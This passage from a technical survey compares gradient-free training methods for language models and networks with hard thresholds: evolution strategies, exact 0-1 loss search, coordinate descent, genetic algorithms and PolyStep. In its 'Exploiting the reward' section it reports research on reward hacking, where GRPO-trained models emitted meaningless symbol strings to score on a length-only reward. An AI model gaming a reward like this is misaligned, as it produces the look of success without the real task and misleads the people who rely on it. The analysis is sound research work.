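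Long answers may also favour ES. Policy gradients add randomness at every token, so a longer answer has more random choices but still receives only one reward. ES makes one random choice, the perturbation, before the answer begins. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes its estimates less noisy on long tasks, but they say they don't yet have direct evidence for this explanation. Long answers could plausibly hurt ES too, because they give a small change in the weights more chances to change a token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

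*Beyond the Capability Boundary* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied weight perturbation to research agents, which search the web over many steps before answering. If every run on a question fails, a policy gradient has no signal. The method attaches a small set of extra weights for each hard question, perturbs them, and moves towards lower loss until the agent finds a correct answer. The agent then trains on its successful runs. It found substantially more of these on hard questions than the original model did.

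But this method needs reference answers. Liu and colleagues report that with a correct-or-incorrect loss, the estimates were so noisy that training oscillated and failed to converge. They replaced that loss with the log-probability that the model gives to the reference answer at the end of each run. Without a reference answer, perturbing the weights helps only if at least one perturbed copy succeeds.

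### Exploiting the reward

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether ES is less likely than GRPO to exploit a flawed reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so nonsense of the right length scored just as well. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was no penalty, or only a weak one, for moving away from the original model. Models trained with ES never produced such strings, even without a penalty.

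Their explanation is that an exploit that works only for one precise setting of the weights would fail in most of the perturbed copies, so it would hardly raise their average score. This reasoning holds for fragile exploits but not for robust ones. A learned checker that accepts a single "{" will accept it from every copy, and copies that are more likely to write it will get higher scores.

The evidence is also thin, since the training set had only two questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other whether penguins can fly. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, the model card for a mathematics model trained with evolution strategies (ES), acknowledges that training also rewarded correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Any method that trains only on whether the final answer is correct has this problem, including policy gradients.

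### Forgetting other skills

Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and, to see what else changed, regularly measured its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. With ES, Countdown accuracy came close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

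After 500 updates, the total change in the weights was about a thousand times larger under ES than under GRPO. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within 0.000001 of their original values, whereas ES changed most weights by more than that.

Much of this follows from the update rule. When the program divides scores by their standard deviation, each update moves a typical weight by the learning rate divided by √N, which is 0.0005/√30 ≈ 0.00009. A single update on any task therefore moves a typical weight by 90 times the threshold. Almost all of this movement is noise, so its direction changes between updates and the total movement grows with the square root of the number of updates. After 500 updates, a typical weight has moved by about 0.002, twice the perturbation size.

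This may also explain why forgetting continued after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. Normalisation keeps the steps the same size even when there is nothing left to learn. A low effective rank makes the noise nearly harmless for Countdown, but directions that don't matter for Countdown may matter for HellaSwag. Stopping early, lowering the learning rate over time, using more copies or leaving out the normalisation should all reduce the drift.

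The comparison isn't entirely fair to ES, since only the GRPO runs had a penalty for moving away from the original model. It also covers only one model and one older skill. In the test with short answers, Qiu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The outputs of their best ES model had a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model, compared with 1.59 for a GRPO model with a similar reward. But they measured this on simple questions much like the training ones, so it is little evidence of whether the model kept its unrelated skills.

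## Direct and exact search on the error count

Weight perturbation follows an estimated slope of a smoothed loss. A more direct approach is to change the weights, count the errors again, and keep the change if the count has fallen. Some versions of this search can prove that no other weights give fewer errors, though only on very small problems.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly on every data set would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many kinds of scheduling, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem remains hard even when a sigmoid smooths the loss and removes the zero gradient, because it is still hard to find out whether a better local minimum exists elsewhere.

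If some linear classifier makes no errors, standard methods find one quickly. If none does, the difficulty comes from the number of features, as He and Little (2023) explain in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. For a fixed number of features, the work grows only as a power of the number of examples. NP-hardness makes it very unlikely that any fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the best classifier on every data set, but a quick search can still find a good one on the data at hand.

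A formula proved by Thomas Cover in 1965 shows why the number of features matters so much. If N points with D features are in general position (no D + 1 of them lie on one flat boundary), the number of yes-or-no patterns that a linear classifier can produce on them is

2 · Σ C(N − 1, d), summed over d = 0 to D,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For three points and one feature this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, the same six regions as in the example with inputs −1, 0 and 1. For 150 points and three features it gives about 1.1 million, which a computer can check in seconds. For 208 points and 60 features it gives more than 10^53.

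### Branch and bound, and boundaries through data points

Nguyen and Sanner designed two exact searches for linear classifiers. Their branch-and-bound search decides, one example at a time, whether the final classifier will get that example right:

1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, and record its error count as the best so far.
2. Take the undecided example farthest from that classifier's boundary, and split the search into two cases, one where the final classifier gets it right and one where it gets it wrong.
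3. In each case, work out what follows for other examples. A point surrounded by points on the "yes" side must be on the "yes" side too.
4. Abandon a case if it contains a contradiction, or if its errors already equal the best count.
5. When a case has decided every example, use a linear-programming solver to find weights that fit the decisions, and record the new best count.

Their combinatorial search uses geometry instead. With two features, the boundary is a line, which can slide and turn until it touches two data points without putting any other point on the wrong side. With D features, it can touch D points. The program therefore only needs to try the C(N, D) boundaries that pass through D of the N data points. For each one, it solves D linear equations to find the weights and counts the errors. An approximate version starts with one set of D points and swaps points in and out until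 no swap reduces the error count.

He and Little proved that the combinatorial search finds the true minimum if the points are in general position. A tiny tilt of the boundary can put each of the D points it touches on its correct side, so those points add no errors. If the boundary misclassifies l of the other N − D points, swapping the two predicted classes misclassifies N − D − l, so one count gives the error for both labelings. He and Little also note that nobody has proved the branch-and-bound search covers every case.

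Nguyen and Sanner tested the methods on seven real data sets with 208 to 1,473 examples and 6 to 60 features. Even the set with six features has about 2 trillion boundaries to try. They stopped both exact searches after 300 seconds, so none of the nonzero error counts below is a proven minimum.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Best standard classifier | Branch and bound | Combinatorial search | Swapping points | Sigmoid-smoothed loss |
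|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 19 | 13 | 13 |
| Heart | 270 | 13 | 38 | 25 | 33 | 31 | 27 |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 99 | 95 | 91 | 91 | 89 |
| Cmc | 1,473 | 9 | 464 | 459 | 459 | 429 | 418 |

Branch and bound made the fewest errors on two of the seven data sets, the sigmoid-smoothed loss made the fewest on four, and there was a tie on the remaining one.

He and Little's own algorithm, ICE, also tries every boundary through D points, but builds the sets of points step by step. Its running time grows roughly as N^(D+1), so with three features, doubling the number of examples multiplies the running time by about 16. For 150 examples and three features, they give worst-case times of 1.2 seconds for ICE and about 317 years for Nguyen and Sanner's branch and bound.

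Because ICE finds the true minimum, it can be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by training with the usual surrogate losses. On six small data sets, its training accuracy was between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points higher than that of the best of three standard classifiers. It usually did better on held-out data too. These gains are useful, but the largest data set had only 975 examples with three features each, and the one with the most features had 89 examples with six features each.

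*Deep-ICE* (He and Miao, 2025) extends the exact search to networks with one hidden layer of K units. The running time grows as N^(DK+1) for N examples with D features. With 100 examples and three features, training a network with two hidden units therefore takes roughly a million times as much computation as training a linear classifier. For larger data sets, He and Miao first shrink the data with a heuristic, so the solution is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

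All these searches use the positions and labels of the examples. They can't train a language model from a remote checker's marks on its answers, because those marks provide neither.

### Threshold networks as a convex problem

Listing patterns also helps with hidden units that are hard steps. A unit's incoming weights affect the training loss only through the pattern of yes and no that the unit produces on the training examples. Ergen and colleagues make each possible pattern a column of a matrix D. The network's outputs are then Dv, where v holds one output weight per pattern, and training becomes

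minimise ½‖Dv − y‖² + β‖v‖₁,

where y contains the correct answers and β sets the strength of a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in v. This is the Lasso, a standard convex problem. The penalty sets most of v to zero. At most n + 1 patterns remain for n examples, and each becomes a hidden unit.

The solver's running time grows as the cube of the number of patterns, and 1,000 examples whose data matrix has rank 10 can produce about 5 × 10^21 patterns. If the hidden units can produce every possible pattern and the network has at least n + 2 hidden units, where n is the number of examples, the problem can be solved in time proportional to n. However, a network with more hidden units than examples can memorise the answers.

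For real data, Ergen and colleagues sampled patterns by drawing random hidden weights, then solved for the output weights. This approach had the highest test accuracy on 9 of 13 data sets. On the CIFAR-10 image data set, it reached 81.6% in 9 seconds, while straight-through training reached 81.0% in 84 seconds. But the hidden weights stayed at their random values, as they would under plain gradient descent, so these results are weak evidence for the full convex method. The method also minimises a convex loss, such as squared error, rather than the number of errors.

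### Coordinate descent on a network of hard steps

Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, a 2020 paper on such networks, applies it directly to the error count of a two-class network. The network has 20 hidden units, and every unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Training works as follows:

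1. Draw all the weights from a standard normal distribution. Set each hidden unit's threshold to the median of its weighted sums, and the output unit's threshold to the value that gives the fewest errors.
2. Draw a random 75% of the examples from each class.
3. Pick up to 128 of the output unit's weights at random and try changing each one by 0.17. After each change, choose the best threshold again. Keep the change that reduces the errors most.
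4. Do the same for one randomly chosen hidden unit.
5. Count the errors on the full data set, and accept the new weights if the count has fallen.
6. Repeat from step 2, 1,000 times in all.

The threshold search in step 3 gets the program off many plateaus. In the three-input classifier example, raising w from 0.8 to 0.97 doesn't change the error count if the threshold stays fixed at 1, because w is still below the jump at 1. But the three weighted sums are now 0.485, 0.97 and 1.94, and a threshold of 0.73, halfway between the first two, gets two answers right instead of one. The program sorts the sums and tries the midpoint of every neighbouring pair, so it doesn't have to estimate how far away the next jump is.

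Different runs end at different weights, partly because many settings of the weights make the same number of errors. The program therefore trains the network many times and takes a majority vote of the results. *Defending against substitute model black box adversarial attacks with the 01 loss* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) used 32 runs to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs apart. The vote was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for a vote of sigmoid networks of the same size trained by gradient descent.

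Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation*, found similar gaps on text when they combined eight runs by vote. The last column shows networks with binary weights, trained by using a substitute slope for the hard steps.

| Task | Coordinate descent | Sigmoid network | Binary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 82% | 85% | 83.8% |
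| Yelp reviews | 85% | 87.3% | 85% |
| Single-sentence reviews | 74% | 75% | 73.2% |
| News topics | 99% | 99% | 99.1% |

Minimising the true error count therefore gave ordinary test accuracy close to that of gradient training, but no higher. Xue and Roshan also report similar training times. However, all these networks are tiny and choose between only two classes. The method also needs access to the inside of the network, because the threshold search uses every unit's weighted sums.

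### Random mutation and genetic algorithms

An even simpler search changes weights at random. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) picks one weight, changes it by up to 0.01, and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. A five-layer network with about 335,000 weights reached 98.30% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after about 2.5 hours, while backpropagation reached 98.19% in 23 minutes. To save time, Zhao's program stores the inputs to one layer and tries many changes there before moving to another layer.

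Zhao used cross-entropy as the loss, so even a tiny change to one weight usually changed the loss measurably. Zhao didn't test the error count as the loss, but many trial changes would leave it the same. The rule accepts ties, so the weights could drift across a plateau until a change altered the count, but nothing would steer them towards a change that lowered it.

Genetic algorithms keep a population of networks and mutate all the weights at once. Such and colleagues trained deep networks this way to play games and control simulated robots. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization* (2019) describes their method, Deep GA. Each generation, the program scores every network and keeps the best few as parents. It creates each child by copying a random parent and adding Gaussian noise to all its weights. Many genetic algorithms also combine two parents, but Deep GA doesn't, because mixing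 weights from two networks could destroy what each had learned. Like MeZO, Deep GA stores random seeds instead of weights.

A genetic algorithm only selects the networks that score best, whereas evolution strategies estimate a slope. *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) calls it surprising that genetic algorithms were competitive on reinforcement-learning benchmarks. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (2024), a survey, reports that Deep GA handled local optima better than a gradient-based method because it can jump across them. But selection only works when scores differ. If every network ties, the choice of parents is arbitrary and the population drifts at random.

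Mutations also become more destructive as networks grow, since random changes to millions of weights will probably break something that works. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) reduces the damage by making smaller changes to the weights that most affect the network's outputs. The method measures this sensitivity by backpropagating from the outputs rather than the score, so it can work with a correct-or-incorrect checker. However, hard steps inside the network would block its gradient.

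### One step of PolyStep

PolyStep, the method that Le introduces, replaces random mutations with a regular pattern of trials. It divides the weights into small blocks, usually of eight numbers, and surrounds each block with a regular simplex. This is the shape whose corners are all equally far apart: a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and a figure with nine corners in eight. One step works as follows:

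1. Rotate each block's simplex at random.
2. Move one block to each of its corners in turn, keeping all the other blocks where they were, and measure the loss. Call the loss at corner v C_v.
3. Give each corner the weight p_v = e^(−C_v/ε) / Σ e^(−C_u/ε), where the sum runs over the block's corners. This is a softmax with temperature ε, and it favours corners with lower losses.
4. Average the directions to the corners using these weights, and multiply by a step length.
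5. Move all the blocks at once.

Suppose a block has two numbers, and the losses at the corners of its triangle are 0, 1 and 1. With ε = 1, the corners' weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The two worse corners partly cancel the better one, so the block moves 0.36 of a step length towards the better corner.

### Why unequal losses always move a simplex

Another natural choice is to test a step forwards and backwards along each axis. In two dimensions this gives four directions, e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂. Suppose the losses there are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With ε = 1 the weights are 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13, but the weighted average is

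0.37e₁ − 0.37e₁ + 0.13e₂ − 0.13e₂ = 0.

The trials found a clear difference between the axes, but the block doesn't move.

This can't happen on a simplex. Let V be the number of corners and D the weighted average of the unit directions to them. The product of a direction with itself is 1, and the product of two different directions is −1/(V − 1). Therefore:

1. ‖D‖² = Σ p_v² − (1 − Σ p_v²)/(V − 1), because the weights add up to 1.
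2. Rearranging gives ‖D‖² = V/(V − 1) · Σ (p_v − 1/V)².
3. This is zero only if every weight equals 1/V, which happens only if all the losses are equal.

In the triangle example, the formula gives 0.36 again. If all the losses are equal, as they are when the simplex fits inside a plateau, the block does not move.

A step that moves the parameters doesn't necessarily lower the loss. Le proves that a step never raises the loss if the loss depends only on a single weighted sum of the parameters and never falls as that sum increases, as with one threshold. A network has many interacting thresholds, so this guarantee doesn't generally apply. PolyStep also tests each block separately but moves all the blocks together, so it generally hasn't tested the resulting network.

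### PolyStep's results on spiking neurons

In the main test, Le trained a spiking network with 128 hidden units on MNIST. Hard thresholds produced the spikes, but the loss was cross-entropy computed from the number of spikes at each output. All accuracies are averages over five runs, given with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Updates | Loss evaluations | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
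| PolyStep | 3,180 | 15.54 million | 93.0 ± 0.2% |
| OpenAI-ES | 485,645 | 15.54 million | 79.6 ± 5.2% |
| CMA-ES, which also adapts the shape of its noise | 64,684 | 15.54 million | 77.1 ± 13.3% |
| EGGROLL | 485,645 | 15.54 million | 55.3 ± 8.3% |
| MeZO | 3,180 | 6,360 | 55.4 ± 13.3% |

PolyStep beat OpenAI-ES, the best of the other tuned gradient-free methods, in all five runs. The comparison with MeZO is much less informative because MeZO had less than a thousandth as many evaluations. For the same number of evaluations, OpenAI-ES and CMA-ES improved faster at first, and PolyStep's advantage appeared only later in training.

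Le also used the Adam optimiser to train a relaxed network with smooth sigmoid spikes in the forward pass, and this relaxed network reached 86.3% accuracy. Because its spikes were smooth, this was not a test of the straight-through estimator or surrogate gradients, so the result doesn't show that PolyStep beats the usual ways of training spiking networks.

The source of PolyStep's advantage is unclear. In a separate comparison with 10 million evaluations and the same trial points, Le replaced the softmax weights with other rules. Softmax averaged 74.5%, rank-based weights 78.4%, and picking the best corner 75.9%. The runs varied so much that none of these differences is reliable. Le's convergence theorem doesn't explain the result either. A version closer to the theorem's assumptions reached only 54.7%, and a single-run check suggested that its shrinking steps were the main cause.

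### Where PolyStep loses

With equal numbers of evaluations, PolyStep also led on networks with rounded weights and with staircase-shaped units. On a network with argmax attention, which uses only its highest-scoring item, OpenAI-ES scored 86.95% to PolyStep's 86.41% in about a fifth of the time. PolyStep had led by 6.6 points when Le matched the methods with an update-based budget, because it makes many more evaluations per update. The two methods were level on a network with hard routing.

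MAX-SAT is closer to learning from correct-or-incorrect feedback, because its score is piecewise constant. The task is to set true-or-false variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause specifies values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them matches, so random settings satisfy 87.5% of clauses on average. With 5,000 variables and equal numbers of evaluations, OpenAI-ES satisfied 98.96% of clauses and PolyStep 98.15%. A specialised solver, probSAT, beat both methods at every problem size, which is a good reason to use a problem's structure when it is available.

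PolyStep's largest limitation is the number of evaluations each step needs. Searching 4,096 numbers in blocks of eight takes 512 × 9 = 4,608 evaluations per step, so 500,000 evaluations allow only about 100 steps. Le reduces the number of evaluations by searching fixed combinations of weights instead of every weight, but this limits which networks the search can reach. On an ordinary MNIST network without hard steps, PolyStep used about 10 million evaluations to reach 96.8% accuracy, while Adam reached 97.7% with 3,180 forward and backward passes.

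PolyStep performed much worse on larger models. A transformer with 4.2 million parameters, trained from scratch to judge whether film reviews were positive, reached 49.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When PolyStep trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen GPT-2, it reached 72.7% if the classifier used only the signs of its weights, close to EGGROLL's 71.7%. With unrounded weights, PolyStep reached only 51.2%, while EGGROLL reached 63.7% and MeZO 62.6%.
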